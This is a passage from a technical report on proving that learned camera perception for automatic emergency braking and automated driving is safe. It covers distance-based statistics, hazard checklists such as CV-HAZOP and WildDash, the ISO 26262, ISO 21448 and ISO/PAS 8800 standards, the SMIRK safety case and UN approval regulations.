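Without a driver, nobody is there to catch the system's misses or supply corrections. In the earlier example, a supervised system could miss one obstacle in ten and still be useful. The 3/N rule applies to encounters as well as kilometres, so about 30 encounters without a miss are enough to show that the miss rate is no higher than that. A driverless system that has to match the driver and supervised system together may miss only one obstacle in 10,000, and showing this takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

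More supervised driving cannot by itself provide this evidence. A low collision rate with drivers present could mean that the detector rarely fails, or that it often fails and drivers compensate. To tell which, the maker has to count every occasion on which the driver acted first and work out what the system would have done alone. This is difficult when the system is designed to brake late, because attentive drivers have usually reacted before it is due to act.

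Subaru's hands-off function still needs a driver who can take over. It works only in motorway traffic jams, under set conditions, and the company presents it as a way to reduce the driver's workload. It provides evidence about sharing control at low speed, but hardly any about driving with nobody to take over.

### After a software update

Under the 3/N rule, a retrained detector counts as a new system, because retraining can introduce failures on images that the old version handled correctly. A strict count of failure-free kilometres would restart from zero. Even without retraining, old results tend to stay in use after the product they describe has been replaced. Subaru's 2023 feature still quotes the 84% and 49% reductions, with a note that they concern the version launched in 2010.

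One response is shadow running, in which the new version receives the camera images in customers' cars and calculates when it would brake, but has no connection to the brakes. The old version still controls them. The car records each disagreement between the two versions. If the new version would have braked hard and the car then drove on through the supposed obstacle, the record shows a false activation that harmed nobody. With 100,000 cars that each drive 8,000 km a year, a maker could collect 30 million kilometres in two weeks.

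Shadow running is weaker at finding misses. It catches an obstacle that the new version missed if the old version or the driver reacted to it, but not one that all three overlooked and the car happened to pass. It also cannot show what would have happened if the new version had controlled the car. If the new version had braked a second earlier, the driver behind would have reacted, and every later image would have been different. The method also needs enough computing power to run two versions and enough storage for the images, which many current cars lack.

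Makers can then release the update in stages, to perhaps 1% of cars at first, and restore the old version if something goes wrong. In a fleet of 250,000, that is 2,500 cars, which together drive about 385,000 km a week. If the update causes a false activation every 100,000 km, there is a 98% chance of at least one in the first week. If it causes one every 10 million km, the chance is only 4%. A staged release can therefore stop a frequent fault early, but a rare one will probably reach the whole fleet.

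Tesla's experience in October 2021 shows how quickly a staged release can expose a fault. The company sent an update of its camera-based driver assistance software, which uses trained networks, to a limited group of customers. A communication error between two chips made some cars misjudge other vehicles' speed and warn or brake for no reason. Drivers complained within hours. Tesla withdrew the update, sent a corrected version about a day later, and recalled 11,704 cars. The drivers were again part of the safety system, because they could take over and they reported the problem.

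A larger fleet accumulates distance faster, but it still needs a year to drive through every season. Cars running an update released in June can cover hundreds of millions of kilometres by September without encountering snow. If the maker retrains the detector every three months, no version will be on the road for a full year, and the evidence for winter has to come from stored images of earlier winters.

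## Hazard checklists for test images

Subaru's engineers tested until they had gone through every check they could think of, so the result was only as good as their list. Researchers at the Austrian Institute of Technology looked for a more systematic way to write such a list for any camera system. They adapted a method from the chemical industry, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and named the result CV-HAZOP, where CV stands for computer vision. They tried it first on stereo matching and later on trained networks. Each entry is a visual hazard, meaning a property of a scene, its lighting or the camera that is likely to make image processing fail. (The equivalent term in ISO 21448 is "triggering condition".)

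### From guide word to test image

In a chemical plant, a HAZOP team examines one section of pipe at a time. It lists the section's parameters, such as flow and temperature, and combines each with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "reverse flow", the team asks what would happen if the liquid ran backwards, even if it never has at the plant.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), applied this to the path that light takes from its source to the software. They divided the path into seven parts: light sources, the medium (usually air), single objects, objects that affect each other, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. These parts have 52 parameters between them. To the seven standard guide words the researchers added ten about space and time, such as "close" and "faster". Some combinations lead straight to familiar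 stereo problems:

| Part and parameter | Guide word | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Object, texture | No | The surface looks uniform and gives the software nothing to match |
| Light source, intensity | More | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Light source, number | As well as | A mirror shows a second copy of a lamp |
| Objects, positions | Spatially periodic | The software confuses one object in a regular row with the next |
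| Object, position | Faster | The object is blurred |

Fog shows how an entry becomes a test image. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Supplemental Material*, give the chain for entry 183:

1. The part is the medium, the parameter is transparency and the guide word is "less".
2. The meaning is that the medium is optically thicker than expected.
3. The consequence is that less light gets through.
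4. The hazard is low contrast, which could cause wrong matches.
5. The test image must show fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance.

The tester then looks for a picture in which the hazard affects a large enough area to matter (the researchers suggest 1/64 of the image) and the true distances in that area are known. A picture with no other hazard is best, because a failure then has only one likely cause. For fog, this might be a row of parked cars by day, with no headlights and a clean windscreen. Lidar works poorly in fog, so the tester would have to measure the distances on a clear day and leave the cars in place until the fog comes.

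According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine computer vision experts spent a year on the list. At least three people covered each part separately before the group compared results. The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. Some meant nothing, such as "remote" applied to the camera's electronics, while others had several meanings, and the group ended up with 947 entries. The researchers hoped that a tester could replace a million kilometres of driving with "the right 100 km".

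### Whether the listed hazards are hard for stereo

For the first experiment, six experts reviewed the 947 entries to find those relevant to stereo vision. They set aside 552 that did not apply and 106 that they could not judge from the images alone, which left 289. They then searched three public datasets for these hazards and outlined at least one example of each hazard they found. The two Middlebury datasets show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows streets.

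Zendel and colleagues ran six matching algorithms on the images, from the simple brightness comparison that Subaru used to more elaborate methods. All six followed fixed rules. A pixel counted as wrong if its disparity was missing or more than two pixels off. The table's last column compares the error rate inside the outlines with the rate for whole images, giving the range from the least affected algorithm to the most affected.

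| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found, out of 289 | Error rate in marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 (12%) | 1.15 to 1.95 times as high |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 (20%) | 1.47 to 1.97 times as high |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 (26%) | 1.05 to 2.23 times as high |

The median ratio was about 1.6. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had roughly the same error rate as whole images, so the difference came from where the experts had drawn the outlines, not from the regions' small size. In the researchers' later statistical test, the difference was significant for the six algorithms together but not for the newest one alone.

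The KITTI figures are the least reliable, although KITTI is the only road dataset of the three. Its true distances come from a laser scanner, which also has trouble with reflections, glass and very dark surfaces. The scanner supplied a distance for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those inside the outlines, so the hardest pixels may be missing from the comparison.

The experiment shows that experts with the list can point to difficult regions. It had no comparison group of experts without the list, who might have picked out the same white walls and shiny bonnets. It also can't show how complete the list is. The best evidence would be the share of all matching errors that fall inside a listed hazard, but the experts did not mark every occurrence, so their outlines can't give this share.

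### What the common datasets lacked

*Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) rewrote the stereo entries more precisely and removed duplicates, leaving 117 hazards. It then searched for them in five groups of datasets. Zendel's 2023 thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, which reprints the work, reports that 48 of the hazards appeared in at least one group and 50 in none. The remaining 19 were presumably those the experts disputed or could not evaluate, for instance because the true distances were missing.

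Larger datasets did not contain many more hazards, because similar frames mostly repeat the same few. The Middlebury collections contained 14 of the hazards in 63 image pairs with known distances, while Sintel, an animated film, contained 16 in 1,064 such pairs.

Several of the missing hazards matter for cars. No dataset had an image pair in which dried mud blurred part of one image or one camera was slightly out of focus. None had a lamp and its reflection on the same row of pixels, where the matching software could confuse them. A good score on these datasets was therefore no evidence of how well the software would work with a dirty windscreen, however many images it was tested on.

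### WildDash and trained networks

The same group applied the list to learned perception in WildDash, a test set published in 2018 for semantic segmentation, in which a trained network gives every pixel a label such as road, car or person. As before, the researchers adapted the general list to the task and chose images for the hazards they contained. The images came from dashcam videos from around the world.

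They changed three things. They rated each whole image as having none, a little or a lot of a hazard, instead of outlining regions. They merged the entries into ten groups, partly because they had too few images for each entry and partly because a picture often does not show what caused a hazard. Blur, for example, may come from motion or poor focus. They also added 15 "negative" images to the 141 ordinary test images. These included an aquarium, an anthill and an upside-down street, and no driving system could be expected to label them fully.

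For the negative images, marking a pixel as invalid counts as correct. Ordinary scoring always counts a blank as wrong, so an algorithm can score higher by guessing. In the stereo experiment, too, an algorithm that left a gap on a white wall scored no better there than one that guessed a distance.

WildDash 2, published in 2022, has 5,032 images and a harder task, in which the network must also separate individual vehicles and people. The table gives the relative drop in score that Zendel reports for each hazard. The 2018 network learned from 18,000 images in Mapillary Vistas, a large collection of street scenes. The first 2022 network also learned from Mapillary, and the second is the same network after further training on a mixture of Mapillary and WildDash 2. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The 2018 results were not tested for significance.

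| Hazard | 2018 | 2022, Mapillary only | 2022, with WildDash 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 47% | 16% | 7%* |
| Underexposure | 34% | 28% | 11% |
| Car's own bonnet in view | 32% | 9%* | 6% |
| Blur | 17% | 23% | 16%* |
| Lens distortion | 15% | 0%* | 0%* |
| Dirt or reflections on the windscreen | 12% | 29% | 26% |
| Unusual vehicles or clothing | 9% | 12%* | 6%* |
| Unusual or covered road surface | 8% | 47% | 21% |
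| Objects partly hidden | 5% | 3% | 3%* |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 3% | 30% | 15%* |

Each of the 2018 figures is weak evidence on its own. The method calculates a drop by comparing the lower score of the slightly and heavily affected groups with the higher score of the unaffected and slightly affected groups, so chance alone can produce a drop. For example, the method gives a drop of 8% for road coverage, even though images with heavily covered roads scored higher than those with clear roads (32.8 against 31.0 out of 100). The effect of overexposure is more convincing because the score fell steadily as overexposure increased, from 32.2 to 23.5 to 17.0.

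In the last two columns, fog, rain and snow lowered the first network's score by 30% and the second's by 15% on the same test images. The effect of fog on a trained network depends partly on how much fog was in the training data, which the stereo experiment could not show. With rule-based matching, the effect stays the same until an engineer changes the rules. Some of the second network's improvement may come from training on dashcam images in general, since the extra training images came from the same kind of videos as the test images. Dirt on the windscreen lowered the second network's score almost as much as the first's.

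Later work has extended the method to other sensors and made it less laborious. Zendel describes a risk analysis for lidar that was under way in 2023. The WildDash 2 team trained networks to find hazards, which cut the work of searching video to about a tenth for six of the ten groups. The networks flagged 104 of 154 overexposed images, but only 8 of 64 with unusual vehicles or clothing. They had few examples of the second kind to learn from. That hazard is also harder to define than overexposure, which is visible in the pixels, because whether a vehicle is unusual depends on what other vehicles look like.

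### Deriving disturbances from sensor physics

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *自動運転の安全性評価フレームワーク Ver4.0* (2025), a framework for assessing the safety of automated driving, bases its hazard list on how each sensor works. It covers cars that drive unsupervised at least some of the time. It cites an estimate that proving such a car safe by distance driven alone would take 17.7 billion kilometres. The association argues that sorting recorded traffic into categories does not solve the problem, because the categories still depend on what the recordings contain.

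The framework instead starts with three places where a perception disturbance can arise: the car and its sensors, the surroundings, and the object to be recognised. It divides each into smaller causes, down to an object's colour, shape, material and behaviour. For each cause, engineers work out what happens to the signal. The wanted signal may weaken or change, or noise or an unwanted signal may interfere with it. Engineers then group causes that work in the same way and test one representative of each group.

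For cameras, the framework has detailed models of three disturbances: something blocks part of the view, the image loses contrast and fine detail, or too much light saturates the sensor. Fog is an example of the second, and the physics gives numbers that the CV-HAZOP entry lacks. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which fog reduces the contrast of a dark object to 5%. With visibility V, the fraction of contrast left at distance d is:

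C = 0.05^(d/V)

The framework limits testing to conditions that can reasonably occur on the road. It gives the example of roads closing when visibility falls below 50 metres. At 50 metres' visibility, a car 20 metres away keeps 30% of its contrast and one 40 metres away keeps 9%.

For rule-based stereo, an engineer can continue the calculation to estimate the distance error. If image noise causes all of the disparity error, that error is inversely proportional to contrast. With the 350 mm baseline and other assumptions used earlier, the distance error at 20 metres rises from about 0.3 to 0.9 metres. The engineer can check this prediction with a test in fog. As long as the software still finds the right matches, a few measurements are then enough to estimate the error at the fog densities between them.

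Under the framework, a car passes in such fog if the whole system avoids a collision at least as well as a competent and careful human driver would. Not every sensor has to work, so a radar may make up for a weak camera. This measures safety better than an image score does, but a pass shows little about the camera alone.

Choosing one hazard to represent each group is reasonable when the physical effect determines the result. If smoke and fog reduce contrast by the same amount, a rule-based stereo system should have similar trouble with both. But a detector trained on thousands of foggy images and none with smoke may handle fog and fail on smoke. For learned perception, the tester therefore has to show that the members of a group give similar results before using one to represent the rest.

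### Failures that come from the training data

Both lists apply to any camera system, because low sun and dirty glass damage the image before any software receives it. But CV-HAZOP defines a hazard as something that causes a loss of information, and many failures of trained detectors involve no such loss, as when a detector has learned to ignore a deer that is visible in the image.

WildDash directly measures how much the training data matters. The researchers trained the same type of network twice, on similar numbers of images from two collections. The version trained on Cityscapes, which comes mostly from German cities, scored 15.4 out of 100 on WildDash, while the version trained on the worldwide Mapillary images scored 27.4. The narrower training data lowered the score by 44%, nearly as much as severe overexposure did in the table. No list of hazards in the test images could have predicted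 this drop, since both networks were tested on the same images.

The Japanese framework has a category for such failures. It separates disturbances in sensing from those in recognition, the later step in which software interprets the signal. But its general scheme subdivides only the sensing group by physical principle. Wrong labels, missing classes and misleading backgrounds would all fall into the recognition group, and they cannot be listed using optics.

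A HAZOP team could reach some of them by treating the training data as another part of the system, with its own parameters. This goes beyond what the CV-HAZOP researchers did, but the guide words fit quite well:

- **No, applied to classes:** the data contains no wheelchair users, so the test set needs some.
- **Less, applied to lighting:** few of the pedestrians appear at night.
- **As well as, applied to background:** nearly every pedestrian appears with a pavement, so the test set needs people on roads without one.
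- **Other than, applied to labels:** the label differs from the one the rules require.

The WildDash 2 team found a case of the last kind. Mapillary's labelling rules count pickups as trucks, but when the team rechecked the vehicles, it found 2,654 pickups labelled as cars and 33 labelled as trucks. A network trained on these labels would learn the wrong class for pickups, even from clear images.

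This approach works only for causes that someone can name. When two networks differ only in their random starting values, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, their training data is identical, so there is nothing to apply the guide words to. The same is true of many negative flips after retraining.

### What measures of data coverage add

The simplest measure is the share of listed hazards for which the test set has at least one image, such as 48 out of 117. It is good for finding gaps, but one correct result is weak evidence. Showing a failure rate below 5% for one hazard takes 59 random images without a miss, the same number as for track runs, so 117 hazards would take about 6,900 images. Hazards also occur together, and covering all 6,786 possible pairs to the same standard would take about 400,000 images, some showing combinations that hardly ever occur.

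Counting the training images in the same way can help explain a poor result. The 2018 network scored 19.6 in tunnels and 31.3 in cities. The researchers suggest that tunnels are dark, have plain walls and are rare in the training data. If the maker counts the tunnel images, adds more and retrains, a large improvement would suggest that the network had too few of them. If the score barely changes, darkness and plain walls are the more likely cause, and better headlights or another sensor may help more than adding images.

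Such counts cover only the properties that someone chose to record. WildDash 2 has images from more than 150 countries, but only about 25 of its 5,032 images contain severely unusual vehicles or clothing. That is too few to measure their effect reliably, so the corresponding results in the table carry asterisks. A dataset can therefore cover many countries and still provide little evidence about the kind of clothing that two of the three cars failed to handle in the IIHS night tests.

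Even a test of 400,000 images is quick to repeat after retraining, unlike a fleet's road record. At 20 images a second, one computer would need less than six hours.

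## Safety standards and safety cases for learned perception

No matter how many images a detector is tested on, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to let it control the brakes. Safety standards describe the evidence a manufacturer should collect for that decision. A safety case is the written argument that this evidence shows the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

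### Where ISO 26262 does not fit trained software

ISO 26262 treats software safety as a matter of careful development. It does not ask developers to measure how often their software gives a wrong answer. Its software part lists 83 methods, from naming rules to types of test, and the ASIL determines how strongly it recommends each one. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, extended their own earlier analysis into a detailed account of how these requirements apply to trained components. They went through the 2011 edition requirement by requirement. (The 2018 edition kept the same general approach.)

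Most of the difficulties arose because there was no complete specification and because people cannot read a trained network. A complete specification covers every possible input, including untested ones, and recognising a pedestrian is too hard to define that way. Salay and Czarnecki try defining a pedestrian as having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, but this leaves out some people in wheelchairs. It also relies on "leg" and "arm", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

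They then estimated how much of the standard still applies despite each problem. They weighted the percentages toward the methods the standard recommends more strongly. "Verification" here means checking a design or program by reading or analysing it, and "testing" means running it.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the model | 50% | 52% |
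| A specification, but people cannot read the model | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems at once, a case the table does not cover.

Code review is affected most when engineers can't read a model. In a walk-through or inspection, they follow the program's logic to find mistakes, but a network with millions of parameters has no steps that they could recognise as right or wrong.

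Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, does not show how well a neural network has been tested. Statement coverage counts the lines of code run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. If no test gives a braking program a negative closing speed, branch coverage can reveal the gap. But a neural network puts every image through almost the same multiplications and additions, so a single photograph can give nearly complete statement coverage. Researchers have proposed instead counting the artificial neurons that the test images activate, but activating a neuron does not show that it responds correctly.

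The standard also makes little allowance for known failures on a test set. In conventional code, an engineer can usually trace a failed test to a fault and repair it. If a detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in its test images, retraining it to find them may cause it to miss others. Salay and Czarnecki note that ISO 26262 accepts a small rate of random hardware failures but makes no such allowance for software failures on known inputs.

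Much of the standard still applies. Engineers can check that a detector's output stays within a valid range, test its interfaces, and measure whether it processes each image in time. They can inject faults by randomly altering the network's parameters. Redundancy also works if the parts differ enough in design or training data that they do not miss the same objects. The requirement to test in conditions close to those in the car becomes more important, because a network may have learned details of its training environment.

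The researchers propose a partial substitute for the missing specification. Developers write requirements for the data and list conditions that must hold for every input, such as that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, or that moving the picture one pixel sideways must not change the answer. A further proposal is to use machine learning only when ordinary programming cannot meet the safety requirement. Conventional software and suitable sensors would then detect any obstacle within 10 metres, while recognising a pedestrian would justify using machine learning.

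### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO published a preliminary version of ISO 21448, its standard on functional insufficiencies, in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. The table gives invented examples for a pedestrian-braking system.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian in dark clothes under street lights, for whom the car brakes in tests | A pedestrian in reflective strips, whom the car hit in a test |
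| **Unknown** | A man carrying a ladder, whom nobody has tested but for whom the car would brake | A person in a costume that nobody has tested and the detector would miss |

The developer's task is to shrink both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as a loop. Developers specify the function, identify what harm it could cause, and look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or reflective clothing. If the expected response to a condition is unacceptable, they change the function, for example by adding a sensor, retraining the detector, or excluding night driving from the operational design domain.

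Verification then tests the system in the known hazardous scenarios. Validation searches for unknown ones, for example by driving in varied conditions, and estimates how often the system will meet them. Any hazardous scenario it finds joins the known group and goes through the loop again.

The developer also has to define "acceptable", since the standard sets no universal crash rate. Suppose a manufacturer accepts one injury from unnecessary braking per 100 million kilometres and estimates that one false activation in 50 injures someone. It can then accept one false activation per 2 million kilometres. By the 3/N bound, it needs to drive 6 million kilometres without a false activation to show this with 95% confidence. The one-in-50 estimate is probably the least reliable of these numbers, and changing it to one in 10 would raise the required distance to 30 million kilometres.

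This approach suits learned perception better than source code review does, because it concerns what the car does in traffic. But Mohseni and colleagues observe that ISO 21448 treats a trained model as a black box. The standard calls for developers to improve the model's performance and robustness, which is itself a hard research problem. Salay and Czarnecki likewise found that the draft standard dealt with hazards and vehicle tests and had no counterpart to ISO 26262's detailed software requirements.

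### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the development of AI components in road vehicles and fills much of the gap left by ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It builds on those two standards, so a manufacturer still needs an ISO 26262 analysis of faults such as a frozen image sensor and an ISO 21448 analysis of conditions such as low sun.

The specification's largest addition is that developers have to specify what the data must contain, then plan its collection, labelling, checking and maintenance with the same discipline as software. If the car will drive past roadworks, for example, the data requirements should mention people in high-visibility clothing, and someone has to check that the images include them and that the labels are right. The specification also requires developers to turn a vehicle-level safety requirement into measurable requirements for the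 model, such as a maximum miss rate in stated conditions, and to justify the type of model and how they trained it.

In the assurance argument, the manufacturer has to explain why this evidence supports the safety claim, including why the test data represents the intended roads. After release, the manufacturer monitors the component for new hazards and for changes in its operating conditions. If a new type of electric scooter appears, for example, the manufacturer might need to collect more data and retrain the model, and would then have to review the argument again.

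ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a common miss rate for pedestrian detectors, so readers can learn little about performance from a claim of conformity unless they also see the requirements the manufacturer chose. The document is also provisional. As a publicly available specification (PAS), it needed less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard, and ISO has to review it after three years. In 2025 ISO added ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of whole automated driving systems. A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation.

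### The SMIRK safety case

Car makers rarely publish their safety cases. One of the few that outsiders can examine in full is for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system for a simulated car. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK with Swedish companies and released its code, data and safety argument. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

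Its operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, on a clear day with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The system brakes only after several components agree:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates that the car will hit it in less than four seconds.
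2. A trained detector, YOLOv5s, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. A second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If everything agrees, the car brakes at full power.

The project team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. They judged that a driver could usually compensate for a miss but could do nothing about unwanted braking, so they put a check after the detector that can cancel braking but not start it.

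The team generated 4,928 scenes with eight computer-drawn people and 100 scenes with five plain shapes, such as cubes and cones. The data had to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and the team derived specific requirements from each of these properties. For example, the images had to show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. Only three of the eight people appeared in the development data: a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual clothes. The final verification used three others: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not developed the model ran this test.

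The second network checks for unfamiliar inputs. It is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture to about 3% of its size and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to do this well for pictures like those in its training data. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. The team switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres because it was unreliable there. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the approach.

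The table shows four of the requirements and the results on 208,884 verification images. A "bad sequence" is five consecutive images in which the system misses a pedestrian at least twice.

| Requirement | Limit in the test | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
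| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Bad sequences within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. The check cut them from 330 to 23, which met the limit, but it also raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, adding nine misses for every false detection it removed. About half of the original 330 false detections were real children whose bounding boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been right.

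Nearly all of the new misses involved the construction worker. The published results by group show that misses of adult men rose from 54 to 2,600, and he was the only adult man in the verification data. Misses of the woman rose by only 13. Since every person appeared in the same set of scenes, SMIRK must have missed the worker in roughly 8% to 9% of his images within 50 metres, which is over the 7% limit but does not show in the average. The team examined the results for children separately, as the most troublesome group, and showed that they met the limits.

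A likely cause is that none of the three people in the development data wore work clothes. The full dataset included a construction worker, as required, but the training data did not. In the American night tests described earlier, two of the three cars had similar trouble with reflective strips.

The written requirement allows bad sequences in at most 1% of cases, but the test used a limit of 3%. With the check switched on, SMIRK's rate was 2.3%, which is within the test's limit but above the one in the written requirement.

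The complete system then drove through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. There were 2,430 possible combinations of settings, and the 25 encounters included every pair of settings at least once. The system braked as soon as it could in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The system also drove at plain shapes in 13 scenarios and never braked. Four of the 25 encounters featured the construction worker, which was too few to reveal the problem seen in the image results.

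Several of SMIRK's claims rest on judgement instead of measurement. The team took the 93% figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and based the limits on misses and false detections on earlier research, rather than deriving any of them from a tolerable number of collisions. Five plain shapes represent everything on a country road other than pedestrians. The team considers the lack of variety in such examples a particular weakness of simulated data. The decision not to brake for an unfamiliar object is acceptable only if the driver is watching the road.

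### From a crash rate to a missed frame

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for setting a limit such as 7%. The method calculates the number of images in which the detector may miss an object from a permitted rate of crashes. The paper demonstrates it on an automated car approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h. The detector used lidar, but the same reasoning would apply to a camera.

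1. **Vehicle.** The car must not hit the stopped car. In the worst case, it wrongly stops braking 19.65 metres away and accelerates. After 0.48 seconds, even emergency braking can no longer prevent a collision.
2. **Frames.** The detector processes 10 frames a second, so 0.48 seconds is about five frames.
3. **Tracking.** The tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A crash therefore takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames.
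4. **Detector.** The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses the stopped car in each frame with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses is:

P = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

Here C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The researchers measured p on real street scenes and added a margin for the limited number of images. They treated crowded scenes separately because they expected more misses there.

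| Scene | Images | Measured miss rate | With margin | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

The chance of a crash, weighted by how common each type of scene is, is about 1 in 10,000 per approach. The researchers assumed one such approach every 500 metres, so this means one crash per 5,000 kilometres, which they express as a probability of 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second. This rate is far too high for a real car, but it is an upper bound, partly because they counted any 14 misses as a crash, even if the misses were spread over the whole approach.

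More evidence would help most for crowded scenes. They account for 89% of the total, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because 67 images leave a wide margin of error. With 1,479 crowded images and the same measured miss rate, the bound would fall to about a ninth of its current value.

The formula can also convert a crash target into a limit on missed frames. If the manufacturer allows one crash of this kind per 10 million kilometres, the detector may fail in only one approach in 20 million, which limits missed frames to about 4.2%. SMIRK's safety case does not support its 7% figure with a calculation like this.

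The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses one in the first frame will probably miss it in all the others. If one stopped car in 10,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises, those cars alone would cause a crash every 5,000 kilometres, however good the average miss rate is. A test set of 1,546 images would probably contain none of them. A stereo camera has a similar weakness when it approaches the blank side of a lorry, because matching can fail in frame after frame, but engineers can identify that cause and test it directly.

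### Physical tests and audits

Approval rules combine physical tests and audits. In a physical test, the authority or its technical service has the car driven in set conditions and compares the result with a limit. In an audit, assessors examine how the manufacturer developed the system, what evidence it collected and whether its safety argument is coherent. The AEB tests in UN Regulation 152 are mainly physical. Approval relies more on audits as systems take over more of the driving, because nobody can test every situation on a track.

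UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system asks. The regulation first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised this to 130 km/h from 2023. It still contains precise physical requirements. When a slower vehicle cuts in, for example, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than:

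v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. This corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². At a speed difference of 40 km/h, the limit is 1.28 seconds, or a gap of about 14 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The formula tells the tester when the car should be able to stop, but not which vehicles the perception software will recognise. For that, the authority relies partly on an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis and its own tests.

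UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The system must monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Approval involves an audit, track tests and drives on public roads, and the manufacturer must report on safety after release. A missed obstacle matters less here than in a driverless car if the driver is watching, so evidence that the monitoring works is part of the evidence that the perception is safe enough.

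The rules for driverless cars go furthest towards audits. The UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, covers cars, buses and lorries in countries that approve vehicles before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also serves countries with other systems, such as the United States.

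The draft global regulation required an automated car to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Manufacturers show this through simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and document the results in a safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). They also need an audited safety management system for finding and dealing with risks from development until the cars are taken out of service. Test environments, including simulators, have to meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026), which would apply to any simulation of reflective clothing.

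In March 2026, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs). The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly contrasts this "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics. Draft guidance explains what a safety case should contain and how to assess one, without adding obligations (GlobalAutoRegs).

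The European Union has approved driverless vehicles under its own rules since 2022, at first only up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. These rules also combine physical tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's documents and safety management. The EU's AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle law, so its requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to a camera used for automatic braking.

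In the United States, a company can put a driverless car on the road without federal approval if the vehicle meets existing safety standards, none of which tests how well an automated driving system perceives the road. Some states, including California, require permits. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect. The United States endorsed the new global rules, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). But Sidley notes that each country must implement them through its own rulemaking, so the endorsement does not yet require American manufacturers to produce a safety case.

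### Whether a safety case makes weak evidence stronger

Supporters of safety cases argue that they expose uncertainty that a test score does not show. A manufacturer that reports 94.4% of pedestrians found has not said whether that is enough, or for whom. In a structured argument, the manufacturer has to state the limit, the reason for it and the assumptions behind it, and an assessor can challenge each one. Salay and colleagues want every step inside the argument to follow by deduction, so that judgement is needed only at the lowest level, where test results support individual claims. Their own example shows the benefit of a structured argument, because they write down the independence assumption and a reader can see that the result does not hold without it.

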